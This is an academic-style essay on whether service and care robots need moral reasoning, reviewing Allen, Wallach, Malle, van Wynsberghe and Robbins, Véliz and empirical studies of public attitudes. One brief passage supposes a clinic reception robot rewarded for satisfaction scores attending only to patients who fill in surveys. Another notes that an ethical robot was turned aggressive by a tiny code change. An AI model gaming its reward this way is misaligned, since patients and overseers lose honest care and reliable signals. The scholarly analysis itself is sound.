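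Part of this disagreement is verbal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety and security. So if a robot foresees that a pan will scald a child and moves the pan, they can call it a safe robot, while Allen and colleagues would say it has done what their fourth premise requires. Ben Byford, another of the eight authors, thinks this is an argument over semantics, since the behaviour may be the same under either name. But agreeing on definitions would not settle whether designers can fix the right responses in advance or the robot has to work some of them out on the spot.

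### Unpredictable robots in restricted places

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that people can deal with unpredictable machines by restricting where they operate. For example, nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but this does no harm because the program can only place stones on a board. An earlier review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews made a similar point about the trains that Allen and colleagues began with. A lift is in effect a driverless train, but it never has to choose between hitting five workers and hitting a child, because its enclosed vertical track keeps everyone out of the way.

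Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it avoids the problems of a humanoid that washes them at the sink and might elbow someone. More generally, people have enveloped an AI system when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries.

Formosa and Ryan object that this fails for self-driving cars. An enveloped car would need its own zones, with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Everywhere else, people would still depend on human drivers, who may well be more dangerous. Even inside the zones, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get through the barrier.

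Service robots vary more than cars do. A hospital can send its linen carts through service corridors at night, and the owner of a household robot can mark rooms it may never enter. Designers should allow for such restrictions wherever they can, and this will probably prevent more harm than any ethical software now available. A dishwasher can be closed off from people because dishes fit in a box, but the more useful a care robot is, the less its owner can restrict where it goes. A robot that helps an old man out of bed has to be in his bedroom, with its hands on him, and most of the things that can go wrong between two people can go wrong there.

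The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, argues that whether a robot needs moral reasoning of its own depends on the range of facts it has to deal with. In a narrow domain, programmers can work out the ethics themselves and give the machine rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Cash machines work this way, and Rosas thought the healthcare robots of the time could too. In his view, a robot needs its own moral reasoning once it can learn about any kind of fact and move around freely. Such robots were a distant prospect in 2019, but vision-language models have brought them closer, because a planner that uses one can draw on broad, if uneven, knowledge of social life, even in a robot whose only job is to clear the table.

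Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built experimental ethical robots, rejects the argument from complexity. All robots behave somewhat unpredictably, he says, because the world is unpredictable, especially with people in it. He is right that complex software is not the only source of trouble, but it makes no difference to the person in the robot's way whether the software or the surroundings caused the surprise. Winfield's point extends the second premise to more robots, which creates a different problem for the argument. If even a robot vacuum cleaner is unpredictable, unpredictability alone cannot show that a machine needs ethics, and what the machine does must also matter.

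Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider the objection that people are unpredictable too, yet are trusted with moral decisions. They answer that society locks up people who violate its most serious norms, and that most of us assume a random stranger will not hurt us on purpose. The philosopher Erica Neely calls this a double standard, because society restricts only the people who have done wrong, while machines are assumed to be dangerous from the start. But her comparison is too generous to robots, because people can rely on strangers after a lifetime's experience with them, and nobody has that experience with a new model of robot.

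A more awkward problem for Allen and colleagues is that if engineers cannot predict what a complex robot will do, adding an ethical subroutine gives them one more component to predict. The 2006 article partly concedes this when it says that a robot with built-in moral constraints would have a "bounded morality" and would behave inoffensively only in situations that fit what its designers had foreseen. Guards and sensors have the same limitation.

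The Andersons think they can avoid the problem by having a machine learn a general principle from cases on which ethicists agree and letting that principle drive all its behaviour. They report that it has carried over to unanticipated situations in their own projects, which deal with limited domains such as elder care. But Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than a line of code. Any robot can be hacked, but the danger is unusually great when its good conduct depends on a few lines of code.

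So the unpredictability of robots supports giving them an ethical check only if the check is more predictable than what it checks. This is possible, since a short program that vetoes certain actions can be far easier to test than the planner that proposes them. But Allen and colleagues didn't show that an ethical check would be more predictable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also thought it inconsistent to expect one machine to be both unpredictable and trusted by the public.

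### A moral setting and a moral role

Allen and colleagues wrote that artificial moral agents were "necessary and inevitable". They reasoned that robots would end up in hospitals and homes, where moral questions arise all the time, and so would need to be able to answer them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a moral setting without having a delegated moral role, meaning a task in which people have handed it the moral decision. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people whom it could hurt. Its trainers make sure it is gentle and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system for emergency phone lines, analyzes a caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the result, but the human operator decides what to do. If robots can work in hospitals as Corti works on the phone lines, moral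 roles for them aren't inevitable, and without such roles they raise no more of a problem for machine ethics than a hospital coffee machine does.

They also warn that the argument could apply to nearly everything. Scheutz had written that almost any everyday situation can become morally charged, because whatever the robot does might harm someone. If potential harm is enough, and harm includes leaking personal data, then every phone, fridge and internet-connected kettle needs moral reasoning, which is absurd. This objection is fair against a careless version of the argument, but it weakens the 2006 version only slightly, since Allen and colleagues used the toaster as their example of a machine that needs only ordinary product safety. Formosa and Ryan sensibly argue that some machines that can harm people should be artificial moral agents and others, such as toasters, should not.

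The distinction between settings and roles is useful, but Fossa shows that it is harder to apply than it looks. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task also automates the moral part, even if nobody intended that. Corti seems harmless because it automates only part of the task. If an emergency service replaced its operators with a system that decided by itself whether to send an ambulance, that system would have a moral role. If its designers ignored this, the system would still have that role but would perform it badly.

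A hospital porter's job description, for example, says that he delivers linen. It may not mention that he should stop for a patient on the floor, because nobody thought it necessary to say so. When the hospital replaces him with a cart, it removes someone who made moral decisions every night and gives that role to nobody, though the managers believe they have automated deliveries without delegating any moral decisions. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, something similar happened with rubbish collection in Los Angeles, where the trucks gained powerful robotic arms controlled by the driver and the crews lost their second member, who might have watched the arm.

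The comparison with therapy dogs is less convincing than it first seems, because care homes do not leave dogs in sole charge of residents overnight, while some homes might like to leave robots in charge. Poulsen also points out that a therapy dog would be better if it understood the residents' values. That seems true, but it shows only that moral competence would be useful, not that it is necessary.

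Sison and Redín deny that robots will inevitably have moral roles, because people decide what to build and where to use it, and can pass laws that keep a person in charge. They see little to gain from handing moral decisions to machines that cannot take responsibility for them. They are right about inevitability, and several defenders of machine ethics agree. Winfield says that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. The Andersons say that what they consider inevitable is the need for machine ethics, because companies are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They would keep people in the loop wherever there is no agreement about what is right.

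The remaining practical question is when a person can make the decision. Formosa and Ryan's main example is the self-driving car, which may have to choose where to steer before any human could react. Most service robots have more time. A robot that finds a patient refusing her tablets has several minutes to ask someone. The review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews made a related complaint, that the book grouped software for electrical power grids, which may have to act at once, with programs that gather personal data, which their owners have plenty of time to check. Arguments about service robots that rely on car crashes also treat urgent decisions together with ones that leave time to ask a person.

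The more serious difficulty for service robots is that there may be nobody to refer hard decisions to. Poulsen and the Andersons both defend moral care robots by pointing to the worldwide shortage of carers. If a care home buys a robot because it cannot find night staff, a rule requiring the robot to consult staff will not help much at night.

The 2006 article describes a drive Allen made from Texas to California. When he tried to buy petrol near the end of the trip, his credit card did not work. The company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious because he was nearly 2,000 miles from home and had not used the card along the way. He rang the number on the back and explained this to an employee, who removed the block. The article uses the story to show that machines already make decisions that affect people's lives. It shows equally well that a fairly crude machine can be tolerable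 if people can easily reach someone with the authority to overrule it.

### The version that survives

The dispute is over the fourth premise, that nothing short of the robot's own judgement is enough. Both sides accept that robots are starting to operate among the public and that a robot's lack of blame does not help the person it injures. The argument about unpredictability matters mainly because it is meant to support the fourth premise.

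Taken literally, the premise is false, because many autonomous systems keep harm very low without representing it. A weaker version is true. A robot needs some way to recognise possible harm and adjust its behaviour when the harm in its task depends on facts that only emerge on the spot, no fixed response is good enough for all of them, and no person can decide in time. If it can't do this, people will be hurt or wronged in ways that a competent human worker would have avoided.

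This version is close to Formosa and Ryan's position and compatible with much of what van Wynsberghe and Robbins say. It does not apply to the vacuum cleaner, whose owner can rely on a bumper and an off switch. It partly applies to the linen cart, which has to recognise trouble but not resolve it, because stopping and calling a nurse is nearly always acceptable. It fully applies to a robot nurse that is alone with a patient in agony and cannot reach a doctor.

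But it does not follow that a hospital should put a robot in that position. The argument is about what the robot would need if it had the job, so a hospital manager could accept it and still conclude that the ward needs another nurse. The case for the robot is better where the alternative is no carer at all, as it may be for someone who lives alone and wants to stay in her own home. Even there, it depends on whether a robot with some moral competence would do less harm than the same robot with better sensors and a reliable connection to a person. The two sides could not settle this from experience because, as Winfield noted in 2019, the only explicit ethical agents in existence were a few laboratory prototypes.

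### The call to halt commercial development

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ended by calling for a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", so that academics could study the issues while the public stayed out of danger. They also held that machine ethicists now had the burden of proof and should give better reasons for building such robots.

Winfield thought the call premature because commercial development of such robots had not started. Sison and Redín similarly wrote in 2021 that no artificial moral agents had appeared in the fifteen years since Allen and colleagues' article. Winfield still doubts that it would be wise to use artificial moral agents in the real world. If they ever became practical, he would want public consultation first, followed by stricter testing and oversight than other robots get.

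The moratorium would be harder to apply now, because a robot with a vision-language model as its planner has a moral vocabulary even if its makers didn't want one. A ban on robots whose makers claim they reason about ethics would apply to a company that tested how its robot responds to a patient's refusal and published the results, but not to a competitor that said nothing about ethics.

The recommendation also needs more support than the critique provides. If every argument for artificial moral agents failed, this would show that nobody needs them, but people may normally make and sell things that nobody needs. Regulators can restrict the word "moral" if it misleads buyers. Stopping buyers who understand what they are getting and want it anyway, for their own good, is paternalistic and needs its own justification. This reply is persuasive for a robot that deals only with its owner, but much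 less so for one that works among hospital patients and visitors, who did not choose it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins did say they wanted to protect indirect users and society at large.

One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples also counts against them. To show how hard it is to say what a machine should do, they describe a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner when he becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breath test detects alcohol and the engine will not start. This car has no moral reasoning, and it does the wrong thing, or at least does nothing to find out what the right thing is. Formosa and Ryan ask why it should be better than a car that could try to judge the situation. If hard cases justified banning machines that reason about them, they would justify banning simple ignition locks at least as much.

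There are stronger arguments for caution. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, sees no significant direct threat in research but opposes putting early versions to practical and economic use. He fears that they would change human morality, for example by narrowing the range of ethical arguments people use. He also imagines machines that copy a person's moral views to save them effort, which would disadvantage people who could not afford one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. A single laboratory robot will not cause this, because, as Formosa and Ryan point out, the risk depends on how many decisions people hand over. They do take the worry seriously, especially in care work.

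Few writers on the subject take a firm side. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. They found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing such machines, two were clearly against, including van Wynsberghe and Robbins's, and seven were neutral. A single reviewer chose the papers, largely by following citations, so this is a rough guide to opinion at best. Reiter and colleagues suggest that artificial moral agents may be most suitable as tools that assist people's ethical decisions, without full autonomy. This is very close to the fallback Allen and colleagues proposed in 2006, and it works only when there is a person to assist.

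## Malle's argument from social role

Malle starts from the robot's job, whereas Allen, Wallach and Smit started from what a robot might do to the people around it. A robot that bathes an old man, teaches a child to read or sits with a patient overnight does work that people normally do for one another. Malle thinks moral demands come with such work and apply to any person or robot that does it.

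Malle first argues that a fixed program cannot fill a social role such as carer or teacher. People are creative and adaptable, which makes their behaviour far harder to predict than that of other animals. A robot that cares for them or teaches them has to notice how they react to small changes and adjust, so nobody can script its behaviour in advance, and it must make its own decisions. Suppose a robot helps a widower dress each morning. He usually chats about football, but one day he asks for his black suit, sits down on the bed with the tie in his hands and stops moving. A decent carer would wait, whereas a fixed dressing routine would take the tie and put it round his neck.

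People also expect certain moral capacities of those they live and work with. They expect a colleague to know the workplace's norms, notice when someone breaks them, and either follow them or explain why not. Malle predicts that people will expect at least some of these capacities from any robot they are willing to form a social relationship with.

Finally, Malle turns to the people who design and deploy robots, suggesting that it may be unethical to deploy a care robot that lacks knowledge of basic social norms and cannot follow them. Whoever gives a robot such a role therefore owes it to the people the robot serves to make its moral competence "adequate to the application at hand".

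### What a role adds

A carer who fails to notice that a care home resident has not touched her lunch has neglected her, but a visitor who fails to notice has done nothing wrong. Allen and colleagues could call the missed meal a harm, but they would still have to explain why noticing it was the carer's responsibility and not the visitor's. Malle's argument explains this easily, because looking after her is the carer's job. It also covers failures that are hard to describe as harm. A robot carer that discusses an old woman with her daughter but never speaks to the woman herself is bad at caring, even though it may leave nobody measurably worse off.

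In other respects Malle's argument is narrower than the argument from harm, which applies even to driverless trains and search engines, because it covers only robots that have social relationships with people. The hospital's linen cart hardly counts as one, since it has no relationship with the patients it passes, so Malle's argument gives the hospital little reason to make the cart stop for the man on the floor.

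Malle also wanted to join robot ethics to machine ethics. There were 41 publications on robots and ethics up to 2004 and 179 from 2010 to the end of 2014, but writers often treated the two fields separately. He argued that neither field can make much progress without the other. Whether a care home may use a particular robot is a question of robot ethics, and the answer depends on the robot's moral capacities. The capacities engineers should try to build depend in turn on the jobs people decide to give robots.

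The conclusion is conditional, though. It covers what a care home owes its residents if it uses a social robot, and if nobody can build one that is good enough, the home should not use one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept that without changing their position. Malle's case for building such robots also depends on his further claim that education, medicine and the care of old and disabled people lack money and staff, and therefore need help from technology.

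### Can any decision become a moral one?

Scheutz makes the stronger claim that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. *Think and Do the Right Thing*, by Scheutz and Malle, defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, this is written OA, OB and ¬◇(A ∧ B), where O means "obligatory" and ◇ means "physically possible". Scheutz and Malle produce a dilemma by taking any decision that affects several people and changing the consequences of the options until each one harms somebody. For example, making a patient a cup of tea is usually a trivial task for a robot, but it becomes a moral decision if the woman in the next bed starts climbing over her rail while the kettle boils.

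Orders can produce the same result. Suppose a robot must not harm anyone and must obey its user, who orders it to do something that will necessarily hurt somebody. Scheutz and Malle use a common principle of deontic logic, that if an obligatory act necessarily brings about an outcome, that outcome is obligatory too. The robot is then obliged both to do harm and not to do harm, which is impossible.

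The principle is doubtful. If a robot ought to bandage a patient's wound, and nobody can bandage a wound that isn't there, the same principle implies that the patient ought to be wounded. But the example doesn't depend on the principle. Scheutz and Malle also stipulate that disobeying the order would hurt someone, so the robot has to choose between two harms anyway.

This shows that any decision could become a moral one, but not that many do. A manager deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know whether it will face such a choice once a shift or once in ten years, and how bad the wrong choice would be. One can invent a dilemma even for a device as simple as a kettle, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins's complaint about household devices is fair here.

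Scheutz also draws too strong a conclusion. In a passage that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, he writes that building morally competent robots is "the only way to minimize human harm". This makes his case another argument from harm, which fails for the same reason as the literal version of Allen and colleagues' fourth premise. Malle's argument does not depend on this stronger claim. Carers face moral decisions on an ordinary morning, without any invented dilemmas, when they decide whom to help first and how hard to press someone who doesn't want to wash.

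### Taking the autonomy away

If a robot needs moral competence because it makes its own decisions, one solution is to stop it from making those decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite several writers who lean towards this solution. Johnson and Miller want responsibility for what machines do to remain "tethered to humans", and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should design robots as tools that serve their owners, not as moral agents.

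Malle would reply that a tool with a fixed program cannot do the job. He is probably right, but a robot can adapt to people without making moral decisions. A robot that lifts people out of bed must adjust its grip by itself, because bodies differ and people shift their weight. However, it can ask a nurse whether a woman who says she is too tired should get up today. The variability of people shows that the robot needs to control its own movements, so Malle still has to show that it needs to make moral decisions too.

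The best reason to think so is that many of the moral decisions in care are too small to refer to anyone. A robot that combs an old woman's hair has to decide at every tangle how much discomfort is acceptable for the sake of neatness. If she winces, it can slow down, stop or ask her, but it cannot ring a nurse each time. Small decisions like these make up most of the job. Debates about robots tend to concentrate on grave decisions, such as whether to give morphine, which are often the easiest to leave to a person.

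A care home could have a person operate the robot remotely, but a stranger would then watch the resident undress, and the home would still be short of staff.

Malle says only that robots should have autonomy if people want them as genuine interaction partners. Many families might prefer a machine that helps with lifting and leaves conversation to a person, and his argument gives them no reason to change their minds. Such a machine may be harder to buy now than in 2016, when Malle published the argument. A robot that plans with a vision-language model improvises by default, so its makers have to work to remove that autonomy.

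### Does an expectation create an obligation?

People can expect things that nobody owes them. Patients once expected nurses to be women, for example, but hospitals did no wrong by hiring men. An expectation gives stronger grounds for an obligation when someone has encouraged it and other people rely on it. If a hospital gives a robot a name, a gentle voice and a place beside the bed, a patient may reasonably assume that it will fetch help if she gets worse, and so may not press the call button herself. Scheutz (2017) connects expectation to obligation in roughly this way in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, arguing that robots in human settings will have to meet people's normative expectations because they otherwise risk causing harm.

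However, the hospital can either give the robot the competence that patients expect or stop them expecting it, for example by making the robot look like a trolley and telling patients that it only carries trays. The second option is much cheaper, and it is the better choice for many robots.

Warning people not to expect moral competence from a robot doesn't work when the task itself requires it. No warning label would excuse a feeding robot that kept pushing the spoon forward while the patient turned her head away. The hospital owes her better care because she depends on the machine, whatever she expected of it. A patient with advanced dementia may expect nothing from a robot, but the hospital owes her at least as much as it owes anyone else. Malle's conclusion is therefore better supported by the duty of whoever puts a dependent person in a robot's care than by what people expect.

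Expectations still matter for working out what good conduct would be, but copying the norms for human carers may not be enough. In two experiments, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues gave 316 people a story in which four people will die unless the main character, a human or a robot, takes an action that kills one other person. Before learning what the character did, 65% thought the sacrifice permissible for the human and 78% for the robot. Among those who then read that the character went ahead, 49% thought the human had acted wrongly and 13% thought the robot had. Among those who read that the character did not act, 15% thought the human had acted wrongly and 30% thought the robot had.

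Few care robots will ever face that choice. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes research by Laakasuo that is closer to their work. It suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey for the sake of a patient's autonomy. If that holds up, people might judge a robot nurse less harshly than a human nurse for respecting a patient's refusal against orders.

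### Do people want machines to make moral decisions?

People mostly don't accept machines making moral decisions, at least when lives are at stake. The standard evidence is *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), which reported nine studies. In the first, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car. They rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, with averages of 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program.

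Bigman and Gray tested whether people rate machines lower simply because they expect them to decide badly, by telling participants how the decision turned out. In one study, a colonel or a computer ordered a missile strike that either killed a terrorist with only minor injuries to bystanders or missed him and killed four children. Participants rated both deciders higher after the good outcome, but they rated the computer much lower overall, at 1.90 against 3.53 for the colonel. In another study, a doctor or a computer decided whether to perform a risky operation on a child who might otherwise be paralysed. Even though the operation succeeded, the computer scored 2.71 against the doctor's 3.43.

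Bigman and Gray trace much of the aversion to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. When the medical computer spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions, participants credited it with somewhat more feeling, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance. Information about the machine's expertise reduced the aversion, but only when the experimenters made its advantage over the human especially obvious.

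Leaving the decision with a person worked better. When asked who should decide about the child's operation, 4 out of 100 people chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer.

More recent research has similar findings, with some complications. An international team led by the University of Turku found that people were less accepting of end-of-life decisions for patients in a coma when robots or AI systems made them than when doctors did (described in AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*). The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* presents four studies from 2025, with 2,604 participants, by the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett. People were wary of artificial moral advisers, especially utilitarian ones, which recommend whatever does the most good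 overall, even at one person's expense. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Malle and his colleagues, in which people were more willing to let a robot than a human sacrifice one person to save four. Perhaps people can accept a robot reasoning in a certain way without wanting to take its advice.

The aversion may also depend on the decision. Experiments in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* suggest that people have no simple preference for or against algorithms, and that their acceptance varies with the kind of decision, especially where moral norms are ambiguous.

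None of this refutes Malle, because wanting a machine to make moral decisions is different from wanting a machine that already works at the bedside to make them well. Someone can object to a computer deciding on a child's operation and still expect a robot nurse to notice that the child is frightened. Bigman and Gray chose life-and-death cases, so their results are weak evidence of how people feel about robots combing hair or serving lunch. The results do count against giving a robot grave decisions when a person is available to make them.

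### Earned and misplaced trust

Some machine ethicists also argue that moral competence would make the public trust robots. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, for example, have suggested that machine ethics is a more realistic answer to people's fears of intelligent machines than trying to stop such machines from being developed.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that the public may accept something that is not acceptable, as many people accept phones that track their location. They add that trust may be the wrong word, because people feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down, but only disappointed when a machine they rely on breaks. They also find it unclear what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, outsiders need to be able to examine how it works. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, there should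 be standards and certificates, like those for fair-trade goods.

A patient who has confided in a robot may well feel betrayed when it lets her down, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because her trust may have been misplaced. Amanda Sharkey's *Should We Place Robots in Social Roles?* notes that social robots can appear to understand us, and warns against trusting them too much as nannies, teachers, carers and companions. Sharkey is especially concerned about vulnerable people, for whom Malle thinks moral competence matters most.

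According to one reply in Poulsen and colleagues, the field does need codes of conduct, standards and certification, but designers should also build trust by making a machine's ethics demonstrable and the machine sociable, without deceiving anyone. Demonstrable ethics would give people a reason to trust the robot, but they might also trust a sociable robot that didn't deserve it.

In a laboratory experiment, 92 people put a series of moral dilemmas to either a real humanoid robot or a woman, who both gave the same scripted answers. People who thought the answers were bad also tended to rate the speaker, whether robot or woman, as less moral and less trustworthy. An online version with 402 Americans gave similar results. So a robot that seems to behave well can gain trust, as Malle would hope. But this robot had no moral competence, because a person in another room was triggering its answers.

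People may think a robot is moral even without seeing it behave well. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with about 3,900 participants. In one, 739 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some of them read that Tom or OmegaAI had very low intelligence but became vastly more intelligent after a scientific breakthrough. They rated Tom or OmegaAI as more moral after the breakthrough, although they had learned nothing new about his or its morals. On a seven-point scale, the increase was 0.89 points larger for the AI than for Tom. The breakthrough also made them trust the AI more, but not Tom. Later studies defined intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, and people still inferred that a more intelligent AI would be more motivated to act morally.

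Myers and Everett point out that this inference may often be roughly right at present, because developers work hard to make capable models behave well. It would fail for a capable model without such training. Their participants also judged imaginary systems from short descriptions, and in some of the studies they thought a more intelligent AI would be more dangerous as well as more moral, so they did not trust it unconditionally. Still, a care home's residents could easily take a robot's fluent conversation as a sign that it will treat them well.

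This is a problem for Malle, who wants researchers to keep checking that morally competent robots are both suitable for people and accepted by them. Acceptance is much easier to measure, and people could accept a robot that wasn't suitable for them. Malle and Scheutz expect trust to come in stages. They think people might place some trust in a security monitor that recognised norm violations reasonably well, but would want more evidence before trusting it to make decisions by itself. That would be sensible, but a resident who meets the robot for the first time at her bedside cannot get that evidence. Somebody has to test the robot beforehand, preferably somebody other than the company that sells it. In his article for Robohub, Malle wondered whether the market would ensure that robots were morally competent, or whether that would happen only after enough lawyers had started suing over them.

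## Whether a robot can understand what its actions mean for people

Before a care robot reaches a patient, its testers have to decide what to test for. Many people would say the robot should understand what it is doing to the patient. Some philosophers reply that no machine could, but the two sides often mean different abilities by "understand".

### Four senses of "understand"

Imagine a robot at the reception desk of a hospital clinic. A woman in the waiting room asks whether her test results are back. The robot looks them up and tells her, at its normal volume, that she has HIV. Eleven other people are within earshot, including one of her coworkers.

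The robot might have understood what it was about to do in any of four senses. In the weakest, it predicts the outcome. It works out from the volume of its loudspeaker and the positions of the chairs that eleven people will hear the sentence. It could make the same prediction about an announcement that the café is closing.

In the second sense, the robot classifies the outcome as harmful. Its software registers that the sentence contains medical information about an identifiable person and that the others should not hear it.

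In the third sense, the robot weighs the harm when choosing what to do. A robot could correctly label the sentence a breach of privacy and say it anyway, because its planner rewards quick answers and nothing connects the label to the planner. A robot that weighs the harm asks her into a side room or shows her the result on a screen. Other considerations must be able to outweigh the harm, though. If she collapses and a doctor shouts across the room for her medical history, the robot should answer at once. A fixed ban on saying diagnoses aloud would protect her privacy in the first case, but it would also keep the robot from giving the doctor information in the emergency.

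In the fourth sense, the robot understands why the disclosure matters to her. This could mean knowing that she has told nobody, that people have lost jobs and friends over this diagnosis, and that she would want to choose whom to tell. Or it could mean knowing what it is like to sit in that chair while a colleague looks away. A robot that has no experiences could know these facts but not what the moment is like. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether knowing the facts has any value without the experience.

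### The case for judging by conduct

Allen and colleagues aimed only at functional morality and left open whether moral judgement requires consciousness, a sense of self or emotions. To have functional morality, the reception robot needs to understand in the first three senses and probably needs some of the facts in the fourth.

Wallach later suggested that testing would show whether a system without emotions or consciousness was insensitive to some moral considerations. Amanda Sharkey finds this unconvincing. She argues that developers would rather show off a robot's strengths than look for its limits, and that nobody needs to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny for long periods to learn that it harms them. She is right about the nanny, but a clinic can test whether a robot reveals diagnoses by staging a waiting room with actors, which puts no real patient's privacy at risk.

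Malle also argues that a robot can do without some of the things it supposedly lacks, such as free will. Some philosophers think moral choice requires a will that earlier causes do not determine. According to Malle, most ordinary people take free will to be just the capacity to choose and to act on the choice without too many obstacles. A robot that uses its knowledge to pursue its goals has that capacity, and people readily blame such robots in experiments.

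A critic might object that a robot built to be unselfishly good cannot help what it does and therefore never chooses. Malle replies that nobody could program it for every future, so it will sometimes do wrong out of ignorance and can do better after criticism. He adds that in a real dilemma every option breaks some norm, and the robot still has to pick one. These replies show that a robot can select among options and learn, which is all the clinic needs, but they won't persuade someone who doubts that selecting is the same as choosing. We can predict how ordinary people will treat robots from what they mean by free will, but they could be mistaken.

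Malle is more tentative about feeling. People often feel bad when they see someone break a norm, but it is unclear what the feeling does. It may mark the event as important, drive a search for the cause, or bias people towards blaming somebody. People can also make moral judgements with little feeling, and anger seems to require some prior thought about what happened. Malle concludes that nobody has shown feelings to be necessary, and he leaves the question to further research. Sharkey cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who agrees that people can do without empathy, which he considers biased and not very motivating. But Prinz thinks moral judgement does require emotions such as anger. Even if he is right about people, robots might reach similar judgements without such emotions.

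Malle approaches caring with a method from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that words for mental states mostly describe how people are disposed to behave. Malle would ask which behaviour people treat as evidence of care, rather than look for a "caring state" in the software. Examples include paying attention to someone, putting her needs first and making an effort to help. He adds that the behaviour must not be merely scripted or a trick to win trust.

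But a confidence trickster also pays close attention to his victim. People find him out, if they do, by seeing how he behaves when he has nothing to gain. They get few such chances with a robot at a reception desk. If the clinic rewards it for high satisfaction scores, it may be attentive only to patients who fill in the survey. On Ryle's view, caring depends on what the robot would do if circumstances changed, so a month of good behaviour at the desk is weak evidence that it cares.

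### Machines that feel nothing

Sharkey bases her doubts partly on biology, drawing on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the attachment mammals feel to their young. Mammals feel anxious when their offspring are in danger and pleased when they are safe, and people extend this concern to wider groups. Current robots have no living bodies, cannot feel pain and do not care even about themselves, so they have no concern to extend to others. Sharkey also asks how a machine without guilt or regret could reflect on what it has done and change.

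A robot can change after criticism without regretting anything, as Malle proposes. Sharkey's argument shows only that a robot will not acquire moral concern as a child does. That difference still matters in practice, because parents can build on most children's dislike of seeing others hurt. A robot's makers cannot count on any such dislike, so they have to supply every restraint themselves.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument from feeling in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep secrets and betray friends as people do, without feeling guilt or sympathy. Véliz regards algorithms as partial moral zombies because they already make some decisions that people used to make.

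She argues that a moral agent must be answerable for what it does, which requires responding to moral reasons as reasons. To do that, it must understand what harming someone means, and this takes some experience of pain and pleasure. Algorithms have no such experience, so they are not moral agents. Their values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

Allen and Malle can accept the first premise, because they do not claim that robots have full moral agency. Véliz supports the second with the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and do not give the robot a reason to help, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That was a fair description of most software in 2021. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar has since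 described asking Anthropic's Claude to find forum posts by people who wanted to get round unjust or absurd rules. Claude was reluctant and explained why, and it was reassured when he addressed its concerns. Véliz could answer that the model only behaved as if he had persuaded it. But if the difference no longer shows in behaviour, her second premise depends entirely on the third.

The third premise is that understanding harm takes experience of pain, though not necessarily the same pain. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can understand labour pains through other pains. But a receptionist who has burnt his hand learns little from it about what it means for a colleague to overhear someone's HIV diagnosis. He learns that from facts about jobs, families and gossip, which a robot could also have.

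Feeling may instead be what makes people act on the facts. Véliz points to psychopaths, who can report what other people think is wrong but give it no weight in their own decisions. They are good evidence that moral knowledge is dangerous in an agent that gives it no weight, but weaker evidence that the weight has to come from feeling, because a designer may be able to make a robot give weight to harms in another way.

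Véliz admits that she cannot prove the fourth premise, that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says otherwise and suspects that feeling may require a biological body. It seems reasonable to assume that the service robots now on sale feel nothing.

One of her replies to critics matters more to engineers than her argument about zombies. She argues that a machine can follow only proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, but the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would still be following a proxy and would go wrong in the next case nobody had thought of. If the reception robot's rule is never to name an illness in public, it might still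 tell the woman, where everyone can hear, that her husband should come in for a test too.

Véliz also predicts that no machine without feeling will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. She therefore merges Moor's explicit ethical agents with his full ones. Her prediction about identifying problems already looks wrong, since language models can list most of the considerations that people find in a written case. Whether a robot can respond adequately to the problems it identifies is still an open question.

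### Sparrow on remorse and authority

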